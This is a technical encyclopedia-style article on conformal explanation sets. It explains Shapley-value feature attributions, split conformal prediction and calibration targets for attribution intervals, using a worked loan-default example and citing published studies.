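# Conformal explanation sets: feature attributions with coverage guarantees

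## Feature attributions and conformal prediction

Conformal explanation sets are explanations of machine-learning predictions that carry a statistical guarantee. They combine two older techniques, feature attribution and conformal prediction. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the input features. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An ordinary attribution is a list of numbers with no margin of error. A conformal method instead returns an *explanation set*, which may be an interval around each number, a collection of candidate explanations or a group of features. The set comes with a proof that it meets a stated condition at the chosen rate.

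Suppose a bank has a model that predicts the risk of default on a loan from three features: the applicant's debt, missed payments and years in the current job. The model outputs 46% for an applicant with heavy debt, several missed payments and a long-held job, and 10% for a reference applicant with little debt, no missed payments and a new job. A feature attribution explains the 36-point difference by giving each feature a score, here +13 for debt, +26 for missed payments and −3 for the job. The procedure that produces the scores is called the *explainer*.

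These scores describe the model, not the applicant's finances. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) separates attribution from causal analysis for this reason. A score of +26 for missed payments does not mean that the applicant's real risk would have been 26 points lower if every payment had arrived on time. That conclusion requires further assumptions about how the data came about, which people who report attributions rarely state.

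In a linear model, each feature's score is its coefficient times its value, and the scores plus a constant add up to the prediction. This method doesn't work for tree ensembles and neural networks, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. In the loan model, heavy debt adds 10 points to the risk of someone who pays on time and 22 points to the risk of someone who does not. An explainer therefore needs a rule for dividing the joint effect of debt and payment history between the two features.

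### Shapley values

The most popular rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's joint earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is a weighted average of the profit they add to every possible group of colleagues. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee later popularised the idea in machine learning under the name SHAP, with features in place of employees and the model's output in place of profit.

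Let d be the number of features and let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first bracket is a weight, and it has a simple meaning. If the features join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the features in S have joined before i does.

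The loan model has three features and so eight sets. Features outside the set take the reference applicant's values.

| Features at the applicant's own values | Model output (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| debt | 20 |
| missed payments | 30 |
| job | 10 |
| debt, missed payments | 52 |
| debt, job | 14 |
| missed payments, job | 30 |
| all three | 46 |

For debt, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other feature and 1/3 for the set of both others. Hence

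φ(debt) = 1/3 × (20 − 10) + 1/6 × (52 − 30) + 1/6 × (14 − 10) + 1/3 × (46 − 30) = 13.

The same sum gives 26 for missed payments and −3 for the job. The three scores add up to 36, the gap between the applicant and the reference. Shapley values always have this property, called completeness. They also give equal scores to features that add the same amount to every set, and zero to a feature that never changes the output. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these three properties and also scores a sum of two games by adding the scores from each game. Largely because of this uniqueness, it is an appealing standard for judging faster methods.

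Calculating Shapley values exactly can take a lot of computation. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so d features require 2^d values of v. Three features need 8, twenty need about a million, and thirty need more than a billion, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each applicant. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the decision trees to reduce the computation from exponential to polynomial, according to *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021). For other models, people use estimates. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, using the coefficients as attributions. FastSHAP trains a neural network in advance to output the attributions for any input in a single pass. Estimates based on sampling vary from run to run and can be biased, as Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking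 XAI Evaluation*. Users therefore often see an approximation of a Shapley value, with an error of unknown size.

### Removing a feature

The table above relies on an unstated choice about how to remove features. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature requires a convention, a point that *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) makes in general terms. The loan example replaced the removed features with a *baseline*, a set of values taken from the reference applicant.

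A different baseline gives different attributions for the same model and the same applicant. If the reference applicant also has heavy debt and nothing else changes, the baseline prediction becomes 20%, debt scores 0, missed payments score +32 and the job scores −6. Both sets of attributions are exact, but the first compares the applicant with a debt-free person and the second with someone who also has heavy debt.

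In that case the difference makes sense once one knows the reference, but Chen and colleagues give an example where it does not. They take a linear model of height, weight and gender with a baseline of all zeros, and write the same model in two ways. If men are coded as 0, gender receives an attribution of zero for a male subject. If men are coded as 1, it receives −10, which suggests that being male lowers the prediction, even though only the meaning of zero has changed. Using the average of each feature as the baseline avoids this problem, but it compares the subject with someone who is half male and half female, and no such person is in the data.

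Many explainers average over many replacement values instead of using a single baseline. The marginal approach draws replacements from the data without regard to the remaining features, which produces odd combinations such as a pensioner's savings with a student's age. The conditional approach draws only replacements that fit the remaining features. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it is hard to estimate, and it gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature correlates with one it does use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues implemented eight definitions of the Shapley value that differ only in what replaces an absent feature, so even an "exact" Shapley value depends on that choice.

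### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. Their original procedure is slow because it refits the model for each new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues described split conformal prediction, which fits the model once and sets some data aside. This is now the most widely used form, and nearly all of its requirements concern the data rather than the model. It has four steps.

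1. Fit a model f on training data and then leave it alone. Choose a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), a number that says how badly the model missed if the answer for input x is y. For numerical answers the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
2. Compute the score on each of n held-out examples whose answers are known. These examples form the *calibration set*.
3. Pick an error rate α, for instance 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
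4. For a new input x, return every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at most q. With the absolute error this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose a model predicts delivery times, and its absolute errors on 19 past deliveries not used to fit it are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.9, 4.2, 4.8, 5.5, 6.1, 7.0, 8.4 and 12.7 minutes. For 90% coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 8.4. If the model predicts 40 minutes for the next delivery, the interval runs from 31.6 to 48.4 minutes.

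The interval contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new one does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. Exchangeability fails if the calibration deliveries were made in summer and the new one is made in a snowstorm.

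*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the proof, which only requires counting ranks. The scoring rule was fixed before anyone looked at the n calibration examples or the new example, so their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If we assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal, the new score has each rank, from smallest to largest, with probability 1/(n + 1).

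The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below the new one, which places it among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Without ties, the probability of coverage is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability of coverage.

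With 19 deliveries, the new error can take any of 20 ranks. The interval misses with probability 2/20, when the new error ranks 19 or 20 and is therefore above 8.4 minutes.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new score is ranked together with the n calibration scores. With ten calibration scores, the plain 90% mark would be the 9th smallest, which covers the new answer with probability 9/11, or 82%. The formula picks the 10th smallest, which gives 91%. It also requires a minimum number of calibration examples. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) states this condition as n ≥ 1/α − 1, so 90% coverage takes at least 9 examples and 99% takes at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n, and only the set of every possible answer guarantees the coverage.

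The argument holds even if the model is poor or its errors don't follow a bell curve, but the calibration examples must be kept out of the training data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model tends to fit its own training examples too closely, which makes its errors on them smaller than its error on a new case. A threshold taken from those errors would therefore be too low.

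The probability in the guarantee, called *marginal coverage*, is an average over the random draws of the calibration set and the new input. Coverage with any one calibration set may be above or below this average. For scores without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of that coverage as Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 19 scores at 90%, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 scores, coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%. More calibration data does not remove the averaging over inputs, however. A method that always succeeds for nine-tenths of the population and always fails for the rest still has 90% marginal coverage. *Conditional coverage*, which would hold for each given input, cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions.

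The guarantee also does not limit the size of the set. A model that predicted zero minutes for every delivery would still have valid 90% intervals, but they would be too wide to be useful. A procedure that ignored the input, returning every possible answer nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, would also have 90% coverage. *Efficiency* refers to how small the sets are at a given level of coverage (in writing on Shapley values, the same word means completeness, which is unrelated). It depends on the model and above all on the score. The absolute error gives every input an interval of the same width. Dividing it by u(x), an estimate of how uncertain the model is at x, gives the interval f(x) ± q·u(x), which is narrower for easy cases and wider for hard ones. If q is 1.5, an input with u(x) = 2 receives a margin of 3 and an input with u(x) = 8 receives a margin of 12. Both scores give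 at least 90% coverage, so they have to be compared by the sets they produce.

### Choosing a target

In step 2 the user compares the model's output with the right answer. For a prediction, the right answer eventually becomes known, when the parcel arrives or the borrower repays or defaults. But no later event shows whether +26 was the correct attribution for missed payments, so the user has nothing from which to compute a nonconformity score.

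The difficulty does not affect every kind of attribution. Feng and colleagues try to locate the step where a team of AI agents went wrong in a failed task. They have records of failures in which that step is labelled, so the method above applies almost unchanged. Each of their sets is a run of consecutive steps that contains the labelled step with the chosen probability. The label still depends on defining that step as the earliest error from which the team cannot recover, and on assuming that each failure has only one such error.

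Feature attributions mostly lack ground-truth labels. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) object to earlier conformal methods because they calibrate on ground-truth explanations, which users may be unable to obtain, particularly for images. If each pixel is a feature, even a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, and nobody can evaluate all 2^10,000 subsets of them. Where the calculation is feasible, the result still depends on the baseline. The designer of a conformal explainer must therefore choose a *target*, which is what the explanation set is meant to contain, and two methods with a stated coverage of 90% may have quite different targets. The literature offers four main candidates.

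- The target can be the exact attribution that a fast explainer approximates, such as the Shapley values that full enumeration would give for the same model and baseline.
- It can be the explanation of the true model, meaning the attribution one would obtain from the real relation between inputs and outcomes in place of the fitted model's version of it.
- It can be the preservation of the model's prediction, in which case the method returns a group of features that should leave the predicted class unchanged when baseline values replace all the others.
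- Or it can remain the observed label, so that the guarantee stays on the prediction and the attribution explains which features make the prediction uncertain.

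## Covering the exact attribution behind a fast approximation

The exact attribution is the easiest of these targets to defend, because someone can compute it. A bank that explains thousands of loan decisions a day may not be able to compute exact Shapley values for every applicant, but it can compute them for a few hundred past applicants, who form the calibration set. The bank also runs the fast explainer on each of them, and the difference between the two results is an ordinary nonconformity score. The exact attribution takes the place of the real delivery time in the earlier example, so the proof by counting ranks applies unchanged.

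Suppose the bank does this for the missed-payments score with 39 calibration applicants and a target of 95%. The threshold is the 38th smallest error, since 40 × 0.95 = 38. If that error is 4 points and the fast explainer gives a new applicant +24, the interval runs from +20 to +28 and contains the exact score of +26. If the bank later suspects that new applicants no longer resemble the calibration applicants, it can check the guarantee by computing exact scores for some of the new applicants and counting how many fall inside their intervals.

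### An interval for each feature

The first papers to work this way appeared in 2023. Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, replace the slow explainer with a regression model. They run the slow explainer on a set of development examples and record the score it gives each feature. They then train the regression model to predict those scores from the input and the output of the black-box model, the model whose predictions need explaining. For a new input, the regression model produces the scores directly, without evaluating any sets of features. These predicted scores may not add up to the prediction, so an explanation can lose the completeness of true Shapley values.

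The nonconformity score is the absolute difference between the predicted attribution and the slow explainer's attribution. Alkhatib and colleagues compute it separately for each feature, so a dataset with 30 features has 30 thresholds. They also try dividing the error by an estimate of how difficult the input is. Two of their estimates use the distance from the input to the classes in the training data. Another uses the black-box model's confidence. With two classes, this estimate equals 1 − |P − 0.5|, where P is the predicted probability, so it lies between 0.5 and 1, and the widest interval for a feature is at most twice the narrowest. For comparison, they include an older method that uses the nearest neighbours of each input.

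They tested all this on 30 public datasets at 95% confidence. The black-box model was XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, and TreeSHAP supplied the reference scores. They compared two ways of predicting those scores, using either a separate XGBoost regression model for each feature or one neural network for all the features together. The table gives average interval widths for six of the datasets, computed without a difficulty estimate. A width of 0.10 means a tenth of the distance between the feature's lowest and highest TreeSHAP scores. The top ten features are those with the highest average scores.

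| Dataset | Features | XGBoost, all features | XGBoost, top ten | Neural network, all features | Neural network, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14 | 0.103 | 0.120 | 0.181 | 0.203 |
| Churn | 32 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 25.484 | 0.197 |
| Phishing | 68 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 20.484 | 0.059 |
| Adult | 105 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 3.800 | 0.098 |
| Madelon | 500 | 0.128 | 0.242 | 2.792 | 0.588 |
| Speed Dating | 500 | 0.028 | 0.113 | 4.095 | 0.316 |

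XGBoost gave the narrower intervals almost everywhere. Its average widths ran from 0.012 to 0.193 across the 30 datasets, with a median of about 0.07. The neural network's average width exceeded the whole range of the scores on 14 datasets, which would make the intervals useless, but most of the excess comes from features that hardly matter. On Churn, the average falls from 25 times the range to a fifth of it when it includes only the top ten features. A feature whose TreeSHAP score barely changes from one input to the next has a tiny range, and dividing even a small error by that range produces a huge number.

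For XGBoost, by contrast, the average over all features can understate how wide the intervals are for the top features. On Speed Dating the intervals for the top ten features are four times as wide as the overall average, and on Madelon they are nearly twice as wide. People mostly read the top features in an explanation, so the top-ten figures are the better guide. An interval covering a quarter of the range, as on Madelon, can separate a very large score from a very small one but not two scores of similar size.

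The difficulty estimates did not significantly change the interval widths for either regression model, but they did affect speed. Without a difficulty estimate, both models were significantly faster than TreeSHAP overall, while with the nearest-neighbour estimate both were significantly slower. Speed also depends on the number of features, because XGBoost needs one model for each. On Speed Dating, XGBoost took 2.0 seconds to explain the 1,257 test examples, compared with 0.23 seconds for TreeSHAP and 0.11 for the neural network. On that dataset, the user has to choose between narrow intervals and a faster explanation.

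Alkhatib and colleagues report widths and running times but rely on the theorem for coverage. The theorem requires a scoring rule that does not depend on the calibration set, but they also used that set to choose the black-box model's settings, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to these experiments. The effect is probably small, since they chose the settings for predictive accuracy and not for ease of explanation, but measuring coverage on the test sets would have shown whether it is.

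### A guarantee for the whole explanation

Separate intervals also don't show how the scores relate to one another. If debt has an interval from +5 to +21 and missed payments has one from +18 to +34, the reader cannot be sure which feature matters more. Even if each feature's interval has 95% coverage, all the intervals may be right at once in fewer than 95% of explanations. In *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024) object to the earlier method because it assesses each score separately from the others in the same explanation.

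Their alternative leaves the scores from a fast explainer such as FastSHAP unchanged and estimates how good they are. They measure how similar the whole list of scores is to the true Shapley values, and train a regression model to predict this similarity. Conformal prediction then puts an interval around the predicted similarity, using the prediction error as the nonconformity score. The user receives the list of scores with a range for its similarity to the exact list, and can reject the explanation if the range is too low.

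Alkhatib and colleagues ran the experiments on 20 OpenML datasets, with XGBoost as the black-box model. They set aside 20% of the data for calibration and 20% for testing, and predicted the similarity with gradient-boosted trees using 600 estimators. They again scaled the errors by difficulty, this time with difficulty estimates designed for explanations, one of which compares the explanation with a null explanation. They describe the resulting intervals as tight.

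A single similarity figure loses some of the information in the separate intervals. In the loan example, the exact scores are +13 for debt, +26 for missed payments and −3 for the job. If similarity is measured by straight-line distance, approximations of +17, +22 and −3 and of +13, +22 and +1 are both 5.7 points away, and both add up to the correct 36. But the second has the wrong sign for the job, which could mislead an applicant who wants to know whether a long-held job helped. A guarantee on the distance covers both approximations equally well, whereas the 2023 intervals would at least show which score is in doubt.

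### The range of a feature's Shapley values

In the same year as the per-feature method, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, put split-conformal intervals around Shapley values for a different purpose. Their paper mainly attributes a prediction's uncertainty to the features, but they also want to know how large a feature's Shapley value tends to be across a population, and in particular whether it stays close to zero.

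One method fits a model on half of the data and computes the feature's Shapley value for every example in the other half. With 39 values and 90% coverage, the interval runs from the 2nd smallest value to the 38th smallest. The usual conformal proof applies, with Shapley values in place of errors, because 36 of the 40 possible ranks for a new example's Shapley value fall inside the interval.

Their theorem rounds both ranks up, which can leave the coverage slightly below its target. With 23 values, the interval runs from the 2nd smallest to the 23rd, and a new value lands in it with probability 21/24, or 87.5%. Rounding the lower rank down fixes this, and with hundreds of values the difference hardly matters.

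Watson and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with ten features, five of which determine the average outcome and the other five its variance. They fitted one model to the average and one to the variance. At a target of 90%, coverage averaged over 50 repetitions was between 89.5% and 90.4% for every feature in both models. In the model of the average, the interval ran from −4.31 to 2.20 for a relevant feature and from −0.15 to 0.07 for an irrelevant one. They suggest using such results to choose features, though they caution that a narrow interval around zero is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a feature is uninformative. They also warn that the method suits images less well, because a given pixel has no fixed meaning across images.

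These intervals do not bound the error of an approximation. If a fast explainer gives the first of those features a score of 1.5 for some input, the interval from −4.31 to 2.20 shows only that the score is not unusual. The interval is the same for every input and doesn't distinguish a good estimate from a bad one. It also covers the scores as the chosen procedure computes them, including any errors. Watson and colleagues list three sources of error: a model learned from limited data, the sampling of replacement values for absent features, and the sampling of feature sets.

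In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into intervals that change with the input. They score modalities (whole sources of data, such as images or sound) instead of single features. They train a separate predictor for each subset of modalities and define the subset's value as how much it reduces the prediction error. This gives exact Shapley values for the calibration examples. They then estimate upper and lower limits for those values as functions of the input. They test the method on simulated data, images of handwritten digits and a dataset about Alzheimer's disease.

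The prediction error depends on the true outcome, so a new patient's Shapley values remain unknown until the outcome arrives, even with unlimited computing power, and the interval is a forecast of them. Chandy and colleagues point out that the intervals of Watson and colleagues have only marginal coverage, and they describe their own guarantee as conditional on the observed features. Their lemma is weaker than that description suggests. It guarantees coverage only on average over populations in which some kinds of input count more than others, and the guaranteed level is reduced by a term that depends on how heavily they smooth the estimated limits. This is more informative than a single overall average, but it does not guarantee 90% coverage for each patient.

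### A bound from sampling alone

One can also bound the error of an estimated Shapley value without a calibration set. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join, so one can estimate it by drawing M orders at random and averaging what the feature adds in each. Because the draws are independent, a standard inequality limits how far this average can be from the exact value.

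Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, use such a bound for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They attribute success to training examples and the reasoning steps within them, which replace features as the players in the game. The value of a group of players is 1 if a model trained on that group alone produces a set of answers containing a correct one with valid reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Adding a player to a group therefore changes its value by an amount between −1 and 1.

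For numbers in that range, Hoeffding's inequality states that the mean of M independent draws misses the exact value by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−Mt²/2). With P players, the probability that at least one of the P estimates misses by more than t is at most P times as large. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives the radius of the interval:

t = 2 × √( log(2P/δ) / (2M) ).

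For 20 players, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 random orders, log(800) is about 6.68 and the radius is about 0.12. The same formula works for input features if the model's output lies between 0 and 1, as a probability of default does. In a loan model with 20 features, the margin would be ±12 percentage points. A score of −3 for the job would have an interval from −15 to +9, so even its sign would be uncertain.

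The radius grows slowly with the number of features, because P appears inside a logarithm. With 40 features it is still about 0.12. But halving the radius takes four times as many orders, and a margin of 1 point requires about 134,000 orders for 20 features. Each order takes about 20 evaluations of the model, for a total of 2.7 million, whereas the exact calculation needs only about a million.

The bound is this wide because it allows for contributions anywhere between −1 and 1. In the three-feature loan model, debt always adds between 4 and 22 points, a span of 18 points instead of 200. A bound based on that span would be eleven times narrower. But the bank would have to evaluate all the sets to find the span, and those evaluations already give it the exact Shapley value.

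Li and colleagues use the lower ends of their intervals to select the examples that matter, adding players until the lower ends sum to at least 1 − α. With 20 players and 1,000 orders, a player responsible for the entire value of 1 would have a lower end of 0.88, which is below the 0.9 required when α = 0.1. If no player ever reduces the value, adding more players to the selection only lowers the sum. The rule would therefore need more orders to return anything, and every evaluation in their setting requires training a model.

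The sampling bound holds for a single input. Only the choice of orders is random, so if the bank repeated the sampling for the same applicant, at least 95% of the runs would give intervals that contain all 20 exact scores, even if the applicant resembled no one the bank had seen before. Conformal coverage is an average over calibration sets and applicants, and with the method of Alkhatib and colleagues it applies to one feature at a time. Once the calibration set and the regression model are fixed, nothing random remains for a particular applicant, so the interval either contains the exact score or does not.

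In return, the conformal method offers narrower intervals and faster explanations. Its threshold comes from the fast explainer's actual errors, so a good explainer gets narrow intervals. A sampler with a worst-case bound gets the same radius for every model and must repeat its 20,000 evaluations for each new applicant.

### The cost of exact references

The conformal method still requires the expensive exact calculation for every example in the calibration set. Suppose a model with 20 features takes a millisecond to evaluate. Exact Shapley values then take about 17 minutes for one applicant and about 29 hours for 99 calibration applicants on one processor. The work is easy to divide among machines and is done only once for each version of the model. A bank that explains thousands of decisions a day would quickly save more computing time than the calibration used. If the fast explainer is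 itself a regression model trained on exact scores, as in the 2023 method, the bank needs additional exact scores for training. An explainer such as KernelSHAP needs them only for calibration. With 99 calibration examples and a 95% target, most calibration sets would give coverage between 90% and 98%.

The computation needed for exact calibration rises steeply with the number of features. Watson and colleagues give figures for 40 features, where a single Shapley value involves more than 500 billion sets. Half of the weight in the formula falls on just over 0.1% of these, the very small and very large sets, but reaching 90% takes more than half of all the sets. Exact calibration is infeasible at that size unless the model's structure allows a shortcut, such as TreeSHAP for tree ensembles.

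The published experiments do not really test whether the method saves a useful amount of time. In the study by Alkhatib and colleagues, TreeSHAP never took more than six seconds to explain an entire test set, so there was little time to save. TreeSHAP's speed makes it a convenient reference for a large comparison, but it also means that TreeSHAP users have little need for an approximation. The method would help most with models that have perhaps 15 to 25 features and no fast exact algorithm, where the exact calculation takes minutes for each case. For larger models, one could calibrate on a slow sampling estimate, but the intervals would then cover that estimate rather than the exact value.

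Later work has tried to avoid this computation. Alkhatib's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Addressing Shortcomings of Explainable Machine Learning Methods*, which includes both conformal methods, presents a fast approximation of Shapley values that needs only a limited amount of data. It also presents a model that computes the Shapley values first and adds them up to make its prediction. The fast explanation is then the exact one and needs no interval, but the user has to adopt a new model and cannot explain an existing one. Alkhatib and Lowry keep the existing model and give up the exact attribution as the target. Alkhatib's thesis also reports that the quality of approximate explanations varies with the black-box model, the dataset and the explanation method. A bank therefore cannot reuse a threshold from another model, and has to compute new references whenever it retrains its own.

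### Choices built into the reference

Even a reference score that is feasible to compute depends on choices that the guarantee assumes. The interval from +20 to +28 contains the exact missed-payments score of +26, which is computed against a reference applicant with little debt. Against a reference applicant with heavy debt, the same person's score is +32, which lies outside the interval. This is consistent with correct calibration, because the 95% coverage applies only to the baseline that the bank used to compute the reference scores. More calibration data would not remove the difference between the two scores.

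Explainers that average over many replacement values involve the same kind of choice. Watson and colleagues leave it to the user, noting that earlier comparisons found no single best way to sample the replacements. In their simulation with four features, where a formula gives the true Shapley values, no method was best in every case. Most became more accurate with more data, and those that accounted for relations between features did better when the features were correlated. Real applications rarely have such a formula to check the reference against, and the intervals can be valid even when the reference is badly chosen.

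Defenders of this target can reply that it separates two problems. The bank first decides what its explanations should mean, and conformal prediction then limits the error from computing them with a fast approximation. This is reasonable when the bank has already made that decision, for instance because it compares every rejected applicant with the same typical accepted one. If two baselines both seem defensible, the bank can calibrate separately for each and show both intervals, though this doubles the number of reference calculations. The intervals don't help it decide which baseline is correct.

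## Covering the explanation of the true model

Exact Shapley values describe the bank's own model. A rejected applicant needs that description because the bank's model made the decision. But an economist who studies why people default wants the attribution that follows from the real relation between a person's circumstances and the risk of default. The bank's Shapley values can differ from that attribution because they depend on the training sample. If the bank retrained its model on another random sample of the same borrowers, the score for missed payments might fall from +26 to +15, although nothing about the borrowers had changed.

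In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) construct explanation sets for the economist. They distinguish model auditing from scientific inquiry, using climate science as an example. An auditor asks how a particular climate model's temperature predictions depend on CO₂ emissions, while a scientist asks how emissions explain the temperature itself. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction and criticize interpretability research for often conflating the two goals.

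The distinction matters even for a single fixed model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Setting the top features to their average values one at a time reduced the predicted risk of default much faster under the marginal ranking, because conditional values also credit features the model ignores. They recommend marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for learning about the data. But conditional values still explain the trained model's output and so reflect its errors, whereas Marx and colleagues replace the model itself.

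Let f* be the model with the lowest expected loss on new data, among all the models that the training procedure could return, and let φ(f) be the explanation of a model f. The explanation set C must satisfy

P( φ(f*) ∈ C ) ≥ 1 − α.

Marx and colleagues assume that the candidates include the true relation between features and outcome, which makes f* that relation. If the candidates don't include it, f* is only the best available approximation, such as the best straight line through a curve. They also caution that even the explanation of the true relation generally has no causal meaning.

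We don't know the true model f*, so we can't compute φ(f*) for a set of calibration examples. Marx and colleagues offer three ways around this.

### Every model that fits well enough

Their first method requires no assumption about which relation is likely. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a model on new data and Lₙ(f) for its average loss on n training examples. For sufficiently simple classes of model, learning theory supplies a tolerance ε such that, with probability at least 1 − α, the two losses differ by at most ε for every model in the class at once. When that happens, any model f in the class satisfies

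Lₙ(f*) ≤ L(f*) + ε ≤ L(f) + ε ≤ Lₙ(f) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because f* has the lowest expected loss, and the outer two apply the tolerance. The true model's training loss is therefore within 2ε of the lowest training loss. The explanation set is the range of explanations among all models that meet this condition. If the best loan model has a training loss of 0.20 and ε is 0.01, every model with a training loss up to 0.22 is included. If the lowest score those models assign to missed payments is +11 and the highest is +34, the interval for that feature runs from +11 to +34.

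Finding the two ends of the interval is a hard optimisation problem. Marx and colleagues approximate the solution by training models on differently weighted mixtures of the loss and the explanation score, then keeping the most extreme scores among the models that fit well enough. The guarantee requires an exact solution, but this search may miss a more extreme model and make the interval too narrow.

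Other researchers have studied similar ranges without a coverage guarantee. They call the models that perform almost as well as the best one a Rashomon set. Dong and Rudin mapped how important each feature is to every good model in *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), and Ning, Ong and colleagues extended the idea to Shapley values in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021), using criminal justice and medical records. In this work the analyst chooses how much worse than the best a model may be, for instance 5%, so the resulting range may or may not include the true model. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that both the size of the set and the range of importance change when one resamples the data, and proposes pooling the good models from many resamples. This makes the range more stable, but it can still exclude the true model.

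The range also depends on the software that searches for good models. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that train and select models automatically, on 28 classification datasets. For each dataset, they found the feature that the largest share of near-optimal models ranked near the top, and subtracted that share from 1. A result of 0.6 means that even the most widely agreed feature ranks near the top in only 40% of the models. H2O's models disagreed much more than AutoGluon's, which gives H2O's users more room to pick a model for the explanation they want to report. Some of the gap may come from the experiment itself. They limited H2O to 20 models because of memory errors, and they measured importance from the weights for H2O's neural networks, whereas for AutoGluon they always shuffled the feature and measured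 the loss of accuracy.

A range of attributions across good models is of little use to an auditor. If one near-optimal loan model relies on postcode and another does not, the auditor needs to know which one the bank is using. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) accordingly adopts the principle that an explanation should depend on the specific model rather than approach an ideal shared by the whole set.

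### Models drawn from a prior

The tolerance ε allows for the worst case, so the resulting intervals tend to be wide. The other two methods of Marx and colleagues drop this allowance and treat the true model as a random draw from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the models the analyst considers plausible before seeing the outcomes.

If the analyst can also sample from the posterior, which is the prior updated on the data, they can draw T models, explain each one, and cut off the extremes by rank, as Watson and colleagues did with Shapley values across a population. This gives 95% coverage for the analyst's particular dataset, provided that the prior is right.

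For neural networks, sampling exactly from the posterior takes too much computation. The conformal method only needs samples from the prior, which take little computation, and it generates its own calibration examples.

1. Train a model f̂ on the real data and compute its explanation φ(f̂).
2. Draw a model f₁ from the prior. Keep the real inputs and let f₁ generate a random outcome for each of them.
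3. Train a model f̂₁ on these inputs and simulated outcomes, with the same procedure as in step 1.
4. Compute both explanations. The distance between φ(f₁) and φ(f̂₁) is the nonconformity score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T scores, and take the threshold τ from them by the same rule as in split conformal prediction.
6. Return every explanation within τ of φ(f̂).

In the loan example, the first draw might be a world in which the correct attribution for missed payments is +20. The economist simulates defaults in that world, retrains the model and gets +14, so the score is the difference, 6 points. If the 95th smallest of 99 such scores is 9 points, the trained model's attribution of +26 becomes an interval from +17 to +35.

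The earlier proof needs only exchangeable scores. If the true model is a draw from the prior, the real data arose in the same way as each simulated dataset. A model was drawn from the prior and generated outcomes for these inputs, and the training procedure then estimated that model from the data. Given the inputs, the unknown real gap and the T simulated gaps are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable.

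In the previous section, coverage was an average over applicants, and the bank could check it by computing exact scores for new ones. Here coverage is an average over possible worlds, weighted by the prior, and the economist lives in only one of them. The interval can fail consistently in some of those worlds without violating the guarantee, and the economist could not find out through further calibration whether this is one of them.

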